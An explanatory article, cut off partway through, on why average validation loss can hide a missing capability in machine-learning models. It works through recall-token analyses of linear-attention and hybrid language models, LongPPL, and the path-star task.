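# When validation loss improves but the target capability is missing

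## What held-out loss measures and how an average can hide a missing skill

Held-out loss, also known as validation loss, is a machine-learning model's average prediction error on data its developers kept out of training. Lower is better. Developers track it during training and use it to decide when to stop, which settings to keep and which of two models to prefer. It takes little computation and often falls as models become more capable. But it can also fall, or match a better model's loss, while the target capability (the skill the developers wanted training to produce) is missing. Researchers have found such cases in language models, route and orbit prediction, and robotics.

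The data must be held out because a large network can memorise its training examples. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that learns by imitating people. The loss measures how well the network predicts what the human demonstrator did next from the current camera images and joint readings. Good predictions on the training demonstrations may only reflect memorisation, so the researchers kept 25 demonstrations out of training and measured the loss on those.

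### Scoring a sentence

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and equals minus the logarithm of that probability. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.61. For a text of T tokens, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, average these costs, which in slightly different notation gives

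L = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) is the probability of the token at position t given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, which equals 0.69 nats.

In *FNLP lecture 6*, Lascarides scores the sentence "I spent three years before the mast" with a model that predicts each word from only the word before it. The scores below are converted from bits to nats.

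| Word | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.0082 | 4.81 |
| spent | 0.0005 | 7.66 |
| three | 0.111 | 2.20 |
| years | 0.053 | 2.94 |
| before | 0.031 | 3.47 |
| the | 0.184 | 1.69 |
| mast | 0.0029 | 5.84 |
| Average | | 4.09 |

The exponential of the average is the perplexity, here about 60. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick from 60 equally likely words. A model that ignores the preceding word scores about 7.6 nats per word on the same sentence. At the upper end of the scale is an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives its loss as ln(50,257), or about 10.8 nats.

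Loss varies widely across the words in the sentence. "The" has a low loss because it often follows "before". "Mast" has a high loss because only the phrase "before the mast", an old expression for serving as a common sailor, makes it likely, and a model that predicts from "the" alone cannot use the phrase. Knowing the phrase helps predict one word in seven here and a far smaller share of the words in ordinary text.

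Scoring also uses what Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. After each prediction, the procedure discards the model's guess and supplies the correct token before the next prediction. The loss therefore measures single-step predictions, each made from a correct history. When a model generates text, it has to continue from its own earlier output. In such a run, called a rollout, one poor choice can lead to a context unlike anything in training, as Sebastian Raschka points out.

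Some comparisons of loss are invalid. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, warn that two models which split text into tokens differently make different numbers of predictions, of different average difficulty, so their perplexities are not directly comparable. In robotics, the losses can also measure different things. Of the four robot controllers in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, only one has a loss that measures error in the robot's actions; for the other three, the loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted demonstration. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that even when two models use the same tokens and objective, a difference in confidence can make loss and accuracy diverge.

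### What the average conceals

Divide the held-out tokens into groups that do not overlap. The total loss is then a weighted sum of the losses of the groups:

L = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + … + fₙLₙ

Each f is the share of tokens in a group, each L is the average loss on that group, and the shares add up to 1. A group's weight depends only on how many tokens it has, regardless of how important the skill needed to predict them is.

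Suppose that 1% of tokens require a skill that model A has and model B lacks. B's loss is 0.5 nats higher than A's on each of those tokens and 0.01 nats lower on every other token.

| | Share of tokens | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that need the skill | 1% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| All other tokens | 99% | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| Total | 100% | 2.4850 | 2.4801 |

The missing skill adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 nats to B's average loss, and the gain elsewhere subtracts 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. B's average is therefore 0.0049 nats lower, and anyone who chooses by held-out loss will choose B. The gain of 0.01 nats would outweigh any deficit below 0.99 nats on the skill tokens. If the skill mattered for only one token in a thousand, the limit would be almost 10 nats. B could then do as badly on those tokens as an untrained GPT-2 and still have the lower average loss.

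A and B may be rival designs, or the same model earlier and later in training. A model may also never acquire the skill, yet its loss will keep falling as long as the other 99% of its predictions improve. The arithmetic shows only that this is possible. If the losses of all the groups fall together, the total is a fair guide to each, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

The problem is older than large language models. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, discussed it for models that learn a probability distribution over images and can then draw new images from it. The standard score was log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a model gives to real images it has not seen. (Cross-entropy is the same quantity with the sign reversed.) Many people also judged such models by looking at the pictures.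 Theis and his co-authors showed that the two criteria can come apart almost completely, with an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take an excellent model p and a useless model q that produces white noise, and mix them:

0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x)

Suppose a mixture draws 1% of its pictures from an image model p and the other 99% from noise. The mixture still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the density that p gives it, so its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image, below p's. For the 32-by-32-pixel images in CIFAR-10, this is about 0.0045 nats per pixel, whereas competing models can differ by thousands of nats per image. Conversely, a lookup table of stored training images produces convincing pictures but has a very poor likelihood on new images.

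Theis and colleagues recommended evaluating a model directly on the application it is for, rather than dismissing likelihood altogether. Their mixture, for example, does nearly as well as p alone at filling in the missing part of a real image, because the visible part is so improbable under the noise model that almost all the weight shifts to p.

The same construction works for text. A language model that writes gibberish in 99 documents out of 100 and excellent prose in the other one has a loss at most 4.61 nats per document higher than a model that always writes well. In a thousand-token document, that is less than 0.005 nats per token. A handful of rollouts would expose the fault, but teacher forcing helps to conceal it during scoring. Once the scoring procedure has supplied a few correct tokens, the faulty model's predictions are practically the same as those of the model that always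 writes well.

### When a capability counts as absent

A model that gives right answers by unintended means is harder to judge than one that produces white noise. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such means shortcuts, which are decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same kind very well. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shapes.

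At least three rules fit the original data. A model could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Held-out pictures from the same source cannot separate these rules, however many there are. Splitting the loss by group would not help either, because the shortcut is right on every group. Held-out loss fails differently in the 1% example, where the model does make errors on the held-out data but the average dilutes them.

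Calling a capability absent means that the model fails on inputs where the capability and its substitutes would give different outputs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a woman named Maha finding her way through a city. She might be using a map or a memorised rule about where to turn right, and on an ordinary day an observer could not tell which. If one of the turns is blocked, the rule fails, but a map would still show her another way round.

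A claim that a model has a capability is always relative to some range of inputs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines a model f as having capability g over domain A if f behaves approximately like g on the inputs in A. Under this definition, a capability can be wholly absent, partly present or robustly present. The star-and-moon network can sort shapes in pictures laid out like its training data, which may be enough for someone who will only ever have such pictures.

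A model may also fail at a task even though it has the skill, because the prompt does not bring the skill out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that people who study language models apply this distinction only to successes, which they doubt, while they accept failures as evidence that the competence is missing. Their example is an experiment by Hu and Frank that tested grammar in two ways. It asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and it compared the probabilities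 that the models gave to the two sentences. The comparison of probabilities often showed more grammatical skill, since it did not also require the models to judge grammar explicitly.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination absent from the training data. Ordinary prompts failed at first, but well before they began to work, the researchers could already get small blue circles by altering the network's internal activations. These were toy models trained on synthetic images, and the researchers hypothesize that the result extends to generative models in general. It is still a good reason to vary the prompt before concluding that a skill is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models*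 (2026) adds that a single test, whether passed or failed, cannot settle whether a model has a capacity.

### Three checks and what each requires

The check closest to ordinary practice is per-subset loss, the held-out loss computed only on the tokens or examples that need the skill. It avoids the dilution in the 1% example, where A and B differ by half a nat on the relevant tokens, but someone must first know which tokens those are. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024) selects them automatically for the skill of using distant text, and its loss on the selected tokens tracks long-context benchmark scores closely, with a correlation of −0.96 (lower loss, higher scores). As *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains, a reference model predicts each token twice, once from the full preceding text and once from a short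 stretch of it. A token qualifies if the full text clearly helps and the reference model then predicts it well, so the method needs a model that already has the skill. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) relies on human choice instead. It takes pairs of sentences that differ in a few pivotal words and measures how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. In its test on stereotypes, the pivotal words accounted for at most about half of the difference, and full stops also contributed.

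A behavioural probe tests the model on inputs where the target capability and its substitutes lead to different outputs, such as a star in a moon's usual position. It may be a single question or a whole rollout. This is the check that catches shortcuts, but researchers must guess beforehand which shortcuts are likely and have a way to recognise the right answer. A probe aimed at one substitute can miss another. For example, pictures with randomised sizes would expose a network that counts white pixels, but not one that relies on position. The question must also be in a form that the model can answer, or researchers will mistake an untriggered skill for an absent one.

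Representation similarity measures how alike two networks' internal activations are on the same inputs. Researchers can compute it in several ways, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), and they don't have to guess the shortcut in advance. They do need access to both networks' activations and, to learn anything about a capability, a reference network known to have it. A related tool, the linear probe, needs no second network. Researchers record the network's activations on many inputs, label each input with some fact, such as whether the object is on the left or the right, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. The network may not use it, so researchers often alter the activations and check whether the output changes.

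## Recalling earlier text: a skill carried by one or two tokens in a hundred

Associative recall is the ability to retrieve something from earlier in a text when part of it comes up again. If an article mentions the lyricist Tim Rice and a later sentence contains "Tim", a model with good recall gives "Rice" a high probability of coming next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. Language models need this skill to keep names, figures and definitions consistent over a long document. But few tokens depend on it, so a model can be poor at recall and still have a low held-out loss. Researchers have detected this weakness by computing the loss on those tokens alone.

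### Why a fixed-size memory makes recall harder

Most language models use softmax attention. In each attention layer, the model computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and outputs a weighted average of their values:

oₜ = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ)

The product qₜ·kᵢ is large when the query and the key match. Because of the exponential, one good match can take nearly all the weight, and the output is then almost exactly the value stored with that key. The key at "Rice" can carry information about the word before it, so the query from a second "Tim" can match it and retrieve "Rice". This precision takes a lot of memory and computation, because the layer has to store every key and value and search them all again for each new token.

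Linear attention leaves out the exponential. The layer can then add each key and value to a single matrix S, called the state, and discard the originals:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ = Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ

The state stays the same size however long the text is, so processing the thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth. But the layer stores everything in one matrix. A query that matches one key also overlaps slightly with many others, so the output includes small amounts of their values too. If each key has d numbers, at most d keys can avoid overlapping with each other entirely.

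Newer designs manage the state more carefully. A forget gate shrinks the old contents a little at each step. The delta rule removes what the state already holds under the current key before writing the new value. Both make room for new text but can erase old text that the model will need later.

### Zoology and the 82% figure

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) traced a difference in average loss to recall. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and compared softmax attention with gated convolutions, an earlier family of efficient designs. A convolution mixes tokens using filters fixed by training, so it cannot easily adjust to how far back a match is.

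Nobody had marked which tokens in ordinary text need recall, so the researchers used a simple rule. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same passage but appeared no more than 1,250 times in the training data. The limit excludes common pairs such as "of the", which a model could have memorised. The rule picked out 6.4% of the tokens in the Pile, a large collection of text.

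A softmax model with 125 million parameters had an overall loss of 2.40 nats, compared with 2.45 for a somewhat larger gated convolution called Hyena. On recall tokens the losses were 0.77 and 1.61. On all other tokens they were 2.52 and 2.51, which slightly favours Hyena. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the total, so they added 0.064 × 0.84 = 0.054 nats to Hyena's average, enough to account for the whole gap. Across the gated convolutions, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap on average. Even a Hyena model 20 times larger did worse on these tokens than a softmax model with 70 million parameters.

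The researchers also tested the explanation by repairing the fault. They added an input-dependent operation to fewer than 10% of a convolutional model's layers and applied it only where a pair of tokens was repeated. The modified model had a lower total loss than the softmax model.

In these experiments, the missing skill raised the efficient models' average loss, which prompted the researchers to look for a cause. Three years later, the average loss of a better efficient model did not reveal the problem.

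### A better average with worse recall

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained a softmax model and four linear-attention models, each with about 340 million parameters. Each model trained on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Of the linear-attention models, Gated Linear Attention (GLA) has a forget gate, DeltaNet (DN) uses the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) combine the two.

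They then measured the loss on 16 million held-out tokens, using nearly the same definition of a recall token as Arora and colleagues. This time only 1.7% of tokens qualified. The share depends heavily on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens. On a subset of the Pile, the same rule selected 3.8% of tokens with one tokenizer and 4.3% with another.

The table gives the softmax model's loss in nats and how far each linear model's loss was above or below it. In the lower rows, Lindqvist and Orvieto follow individual rare tokens from their first mention to their second, separating cases where the token just before the rare one was the same both times from cases where it differed.

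| Group of tokens | Number (rounded) | Softmax | KDA | GDN | DN | GLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokens | 15.7 million | 2.39 | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| All recall tokens | 273,000 | 0.89 | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Recall, 1–511 tokens back | 227,000 | 0.77 | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Recall, 512 or more back | 46,000 | 1.45 | +0.33 | +0.39 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
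| Rare token, first mention | 35,000 | 5.79 | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Second mention, different preceding token, 1–511 back | 16,000 | 4.03 | −0.11 | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Second mention, different preceding token, 512 or more back | 3,500 | 5.36 | +0.02 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Second mention, same preceding token, 1–511 back | 12,500 | 1.79 | +0.13 | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Second mention, same preceding token, 512 or more back | 3,200 | 2.41 | +0.52 | +0.63 | +0.66 | +0.85 |

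KDA is the striking case. It is 0.02 nats better than softmax attention on standard tokens and 0.12 nats worse on recall tokens. Weighting each difference by its share of the tokens gives the difference in total loss:

0.983 × (−0.02) + 0.017 × 0.12 = −0.0197 + 0.0020 ≈ −0.018

KDA's total loss is thus about 0.018 nats lower, although its recall is worse. The published differences are rounded to the nearest hundredth, so the true advantage could be from about 0.013 to 0.023 nats. The two totals would be equal only if KDA's deficit on recall tokens were nearly ten times larger, at about 1.16 nats.

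The other three linear models have a higher total loss than softmax attention, but recall explains little of the difference. DeltaNet's total is about 0.042 nats higher, and recall tokens contribute only 0.003 of that, or 7%. For Gated DeltaNet, the share is roughly a fifth. In *Zoology*, recall tokens accounted for an average of 82% of the gap. These newer models have mostly caught up with softmax attention on recall tokens, and the remaining recall gap is too small to notice in the total loss.

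The rows on rare tokens show more precisely where the linear models are weak. All five models do about equally badly at a token's first mention, when there is nothing to recall. At a distant second mention, the linear models are 0.02 to 0.20 nats behind if the preceding token differs from the one before the first mention, and 0.52 to 0.85 nats behind if it is the same and so gives an exact cue. With an exact cue, the softmax model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 9%, and KDA about 5%. Such tokens make up only one in 5,000 of the held-out text, so this deficit adds just 0.0001 nats to KDA's average.

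### Questions that hide the difference

Per-subset loss shows that KDA predicts recall tokens less well. Whether this affects what the model can do turned out to depend on how the researchers tested it. They used six standard tests in which the answer is in a document the model has just read. In two, the model extracts facts, such as a film's director from a web page. The other four are question-answering sets, which the researchers phrased as sentences to complete.

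For each test, Lindqvist and Orvieto also tried a prefix prompt, made up of the four words just before the answer in the document. If a document says that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen, the usual prompt asks where she left it, while the prefix prompt is "her notebook in the", which the model should continue with "kitchen". The figures below are average accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Prompt | Softmax | KDA |
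|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts (2 tests) | Usual | 52.1 | 21.0 |
| Extracting facts (2 tests) | Four-word prefix | 67.7 | 25.5 |
| Answering questions (4 tests) | Usual | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| Answering questions (4 tests) | Four-word prefix | 68.7 | 52.6 |

With the usual prompts, KDA is slightly ahead on the four question-answering tests. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen agreement with the total loss and might have concluded that KDA's recall was sound. With the prefix prompts, KDA is 16 points behind. To answer an ordinary question, a model has to interpret it as well as find the answer, and both of these small models often fail to interpret it. The extraction tests show a large gap with either kind of prompt, because their usual prompts already resemble the wording of the document.

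Some correct answers did not come from the document. The researchers also tested the models after replacing the answer throughout each document with random words. On the trivia set, with the usual prompt, the softmax model gave the replacement 16.4% of the time and KDA 14.4%. Both gave the original answer, which was no longer in the document, about as often as they had answered correctly with no document. This suggests they were using facts learned in training. With the prefix prompt, the softmax model gave the replacement 73.8% of the time and KDA 60.3%. A test of recall therefore needs answers the model could not have learned in training.

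### Storage that ordinary training leaves unused

The obvious explanation for poor recall is that the state is too small. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this on a synthetic task that Arora and colleagues devised. A model reads a list of random keys, each paired with a random value, and must produce the right value whenever a key appears again. Because the pairs are random, the model can't have memorised them in training. In small models, the number of pairs that a linear-attention layer could retrieve was proportional to the size of its state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers. Changing the number of parameters without changing the state size made much less difference.

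Each layer of the language models has a state of 131,072 numbers. By this rule, with a small correction for the larger vocabulary, that should be enough for about 3,600 pairs. When the researchers trained single layers of that size on lists of 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 pairs, and plain linear attention, which has neither a forget gate nor the delta rule, retrieved 3,018. A full language model has 20 such layers and reads only 4,096 tokens at a time, so it should have ample room.

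The trained language models did not use that room. The researchers gave the softmax model and DeltaNet a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by the same passage again, and counted how many tokens of the repetition each predicted correctly. The softmax model scored 95.4% and DeltaNet 56%. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, the same as it scores without seeing the passage first. Under teacher forcing, half of the tokens in ordinary prose can be guessed from the words before them.

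After further training on copying alone, DeltaNet scored 99.8% on passages of that length, with its architecture and state unchanged. This showed that the architecture could learn the skill and that ordinary training had failed to teach it. However, the specialised training also cut the model's accuracy on text it had not seen before from 49.4% to 22.4%.

Lindqvist and Orvieto attribute this partly to the small share of recall tokens. The training loss, like the held-out loss, is an average over tokens, so a skill that matters for 1.7% of them has little influence on what the model learns. But the softmax model learned to copy from the same data, so the architecture matters too. Linear attention seems to need a stronger training signal to learn recall, and ordinary text provides only a weak one.

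### Restoring recall at the price of a higher loss

The researchers tried two ways of making recall count for more in training. The simpler was to copy spans of text, averaging 64 tokens, to later points in the same passage until about 10% of the training text was repetition. This raised the share of recall tokens from 1.7% to 2.86%.

The other method changes the weight of each token in the loss. It adapts LongCE, a training loss from *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, and its name is Thresholded LongCE, or TLCE. The model predicts each token twice, once from the full preceding text and once from a window of at most 512 tokens. Let Δ be the gain from the longer text:

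Δ = ln p(token | full text) − ln p(token | short window)

A token gets a weight of e^Δ, capped at 5, if Δ exceeds 1 nat and the short window already contains at least 128 tokens. Every other token gets a weight of 1.

The researchers applied these methods to KDA during the last 20% of training and compared them with ordinary training and with a cruder method that multiplied the weight of every recall token by five. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the six tests.

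| Last 20% of training | Held-out loss | Usual prompts | Four-word prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3439 | 27.1 | 43.6 |
| Recall tokens weighted by five | 2.3602 | 29.0 | 49.5 |
| Repeated sentences | 2.3562 | 30.8 | 58.7 |
| TLCE | 2.3772 | 33.3 | 51.7 |
| Repeated sentences and TLCE | 2.3977 | 36.4 | 66.1 |

Every method that improved recall raised the held-out loss, and the best one raised it most. Someone choosing among these five models by held-out loss would pick the one with the worst recall. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 22.5-point gain from combining the methods.

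With both methods, all four linear models beat the ordinary softmax model on distant recall tokens by 0.03 to 0.15 nats. That comparison favours the linear models, because the softmax model was trained without either method. With both, it improved by 0.37 nats on those tokens and again beat every linear model. Using both methods throughout KDA's training, instead of only at the end, also helped. Its accuracy at extracting facts reached 48.9%, close to the ordinary softmax model's 52.1%, and its general language modelling suffered no more than when the methods were used only at the end.

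The table also shows that per-subset loss can be misleading. Multiplying the weight of recall tokens by five substantially reduced the loss on those tokens, but improved the six tests less than the other methods did. The rule for finding recall tokens only approximates the skill. For example, it misses a reference to "the lyricist" that depends on an earlier "Tim Rice". A model can get better at what the rule covers without improving as much elsewhere.

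A model can also predict single tokens well and still fail to give a correct answer. In one test, Gated DeltaNet had to report a number hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens. After training with both methods, it produced the full number only 4% of the time with one form of prompt, down from 72%. Under teacher forcing, its accuracy on the individual tokens of the number fell only from 95% to 88%. When the prompt repeated the exact words before the number, its success rate rose from 62% to 88%. Per-subset loss is also a teacher-forced score, so it may not reveal such failures.

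### LongPPL: choosing tokens with a reference model

Evaluating models on long documents raises the same difficulty, since much of the information a model needs may be thousands of tokens back. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* found that perplexity may reflect only how well a model uses nearby text. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* attributes this to averaging over all tokens, which hides how well the model predicts the few key tokens that depend on distant text. It proposes LongPPL, which measures perplexity on those tokens alone.

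Repeated word pairs are a poor guide to which tokens these are. The reference model that selects them is usually Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. For each token t, let ℓ_full(t) be the reference model's loss given all the preceding text, and ℓ_short(t) its loss given only a nearby stretch. Recent studies define the set K of key tokens as

K = { t : ℓ_short(t) − ℓ_full(t) > 2 and ℓ_full(t) < 2 }

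The first condition requires the full text to make the token at least e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The second requires the reference model to give the token a probability of at least 13.5% given the full text, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. Suppose a surname has a probability of 3% given the nearby text and 40% given the whole document. Its loss falls from 3.51 to 0.92 nats, so it meets both conditions. A common word whose probability rises from 60% to 65% fails the first condition.

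The model M under evaluation is then scored on the key tokens only, with the full text available:

LongPPL(M) = exp( (1/|K|) · Σ ℓ_M(t) ), summed over all t in K

The logarithm of LongPPL is therefore an ordinary per-subset loss in nats. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), key tokens made up 1.42% of the text, or 4.7 million of 328 million tokens. The text came from 10,000 US government reports, each cut to about 32,000 tokens, and the short stretch was 4,096 tokens. For comparison, the researchers also computed perplexity on the tokens that the reference model predicted better from the short stretch than from the full text. These made up another 25.2% of the text.

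During long-document training of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, LongPPL fell steadily while scores on RULER, a set of tests that require a model to find and use information in long texts, generally rose. The earlier correlation of −0.96 came from comparing different models, but this result shows that LongPPL can also track a single model as it learns.

### Equal validation loss, unequal progress

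Many recent language models are hybrids, in which some layers use full softmax attention and the others use a more efficient substitute. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* compares a model that uses full attention throughout with six hybrids that alternate the two kinds of layer. In three of the hybrids, the substitute is sliding-window attention, which is softmax attention limited to the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. In the other three, the substitute layers keep a fixed-size state.

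The researchers trained all seven designs at four sizes, from 15 to 104 million parameters, and with six amounts of data. They fitted curves to the results to predict the loss of models with 480 million parameters. At that size they trained only the full-attention model and the hybrid with the 128-token window, to check the predictions.

The seven designs have nearly the same predicted validation loss for every amount of training data, but their LongPPL differs widely after little training, when the hybrid with the 2,048-token window is by far the worst. The gaps shrink with more training until all seven reach similar levels. Nearly equal validation loss therefore corresponded to similar capability only by the end of training.

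Dilution only partly explains why validation loss did not show the difference. The researchers measured validation loss on 40,000 web documents with a median length of 269 tokens, most of which fit within a 2,048-token window, but computed LongPPL on government reports averaging 13,300 tokens. Very few tokens in the validation set can have required long-range recall, so the loss on them would have revealed little about that skill however they were grouped.

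In a smaller experiment in the same study, which measured results instead of predicting them, the two scores disagreed. The researchers trained 15-million-parameter hybrids based on Gated DeltaNet, with and without an extra component that mixes neighbouring tokens.

| Training tokens per parameter | Validation loss, with | Validation loss, without | LongPPL, with | LongPPL, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
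| 100 | 4.336 | 4.368 | 80.79 | 91.35 |
| 200 | 4.163 | 4.179 | 19.23 | 24.96 |
| 500 | 4.014 | 4.028 | 12.85 | 12.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.929 | 3.942 | 11.36 | 11.01 |

The extra component lowers validation loss at every stage, but it improves LongPPL only at first and slightly worsens it from 500 tokens per parameter onwards. The table also shows that skills develop unevenly. Between 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, the validation loss of the model without the component falls by 0.19 nats, while its loss on key tokens falls by 1.30.

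### Large-window laziness

The hybrid with the largest window was the slowest to learn to use distant text, an effect that *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* calls "large-window laziness". The proposed explanation is that a window of 2,048 tokens already contains nearly everything that helps to predict the next token. The full-attention layers can use text from further back, but this improves predictions only slightly, so the training signal for learning to do it is weak. With a window of 128 tokens, much more of the useful text lies outside the window, where only the full-attention layers can reach it.

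The explanation requires that the full-attention layers handle long-range dependencies. The researchers confirmed this by limiting one kind of layer at a time to about 2,000 tokens of context in trained hybrids. Restricting the cheaper layers hardly changed LongPPL, while restricting the full-attention layers raised it sharply. In a second test, the researchers hid one of eight numbers in a long text and trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to identify it. In the hybrid with the 128-token window, probe accuracy jumped from 33% to 77% at a single full-attention layer.

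To see when the skill developed, the researchers identified the two strongest retrieval heads in each trained hybrid and followed them back through copies of the model saved during training. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and a retrieval head is one that puts much of its weight on the place in the text that holds the answer. In the hybrid with the 2,048-token window, these heads spread their weight widely for much longer and took longer to settle into their final form than in any other hybrid.

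In separate runs of 4,000 training steps, the researchers measured how strongly training adjusted the main retrieval head. In the hybrid with the 2,048-token window, this head received little adjustment until about step 1,500. The other heads in the same model showed no such delay, so the model was not learning slowly overall. Because the researchers varied the window size themselves, they have good evidence that large windows cause the delay. Their explanation of why is less certain, because it relies on measurements in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Text more than 2,048 tokens back has little influence on that model's predictions, and the researchers assume the same is true of their much smaller models.

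They then used the explanation to design a better hybrid, which kept the 128-token window but removed word-order information from the full-attention layers. Earlier work had found that this change helps long-range retrieval. Validation loss hardly moved, but LongPPL fell substantially. The results of the behavioural tests were consistent with the fall in LongPPL. At the larger of two sizes, the change raised accuracy at finding hidden items in long texts from 66% to 82%, while the average over 19 tests on short texts stayed at 41.3%.

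### The limits of LongPPL

Because the reference model must already have the skill, a stronger model gets no credit for using distant clues that Llama-3.1-8B misses. TLCE has a similar weakness in training because it gives no extra weight to clues that the model does not yet use. Both methods also start from a named skill, whereas other methods look for groups of tokens without naming them first.

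The share of tokens that count as benefiting from distant text also depends on the thresholds. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that, in almost all settings, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict when the available text doubled in length. Most of these gains must be too small to pass a threshold of 2 nats. LongPPL therefore measures performance on the tokens that distant text helps most and leaves out many that it helps a little.

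The estimate becomes unstable when there are few key tokens. In the hybrid study, documents with fewer than 10 key tokens sometimes gave extremely high values, so the researchers dropped all documents below that threshold, about 11% of the total. Qiao and colleagues pooled the key tokens from all their documents before averaging, so no single document could have much effect.

LongPPL is also a poor choice when the difficulty does not lie in using distant text. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems with worked solutions in 14 styles. They tried to predict which style would teach the model best, using the probability it assigned to the solutions before training. Plain perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the model's later accuracy, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60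 and 0.62. The researchers suggest that the solutions were too short for a long-context measure to help. That can only be part of the explanation, because the short contexts they used for LongPPL were 64 and 256 tokens, and the average solution was longer than 256 tokens in eight of the 14 styles.

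## Finding a path in a graph when the training input gives most of the answer away

Only one or two tokens in a hundred depend on recalling earlier text, so a weakness in recall can disappear in the average loss. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task where the average loss can still look good even though the missing skill determines as many as one token in four. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier tokens during training, and from these it can work out almost everything that follows without solving the problem.

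### The path-star task

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A path-star graph has a central node and d separate arms of equal length running out from it. The model receives a list of all the edges in random order, followed by the centre and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. It must write out the path from the centre to the goal.

For example, a graph might have three arms, with numbers as the names of the nodes:

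- 17 → 42 → 8 → 63
- 17 → 5 → 91 → 30
- 17 → 76 → 24 → 11

If the goal is 30, the input is

8 63 | 17 5 | 24 11 | 17 42 | 91 30 | 76 24 | 42 8 | 17 76 | 5 91 / 17 30 =

and the correct answer is 17 5 91 30. Every graph has new names and a new order of edges, so the model needs a general method.

The easy method is to work backward from the goal, 30. Only one edge ends at 30, and it comes from 91. Only one ends at 91, and it comes from 5, which is next to the centre. The answer is this chain in reverse. The only choice in the task is which arm to enter, because the arms don't branch.

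### How teacher forcing supplies a shortcut

In training, the model predicts the nodes of the answer one at a time, with the correct previous node already in its input. It can copy the opening 17 from the prompt. The other predictions look like this:

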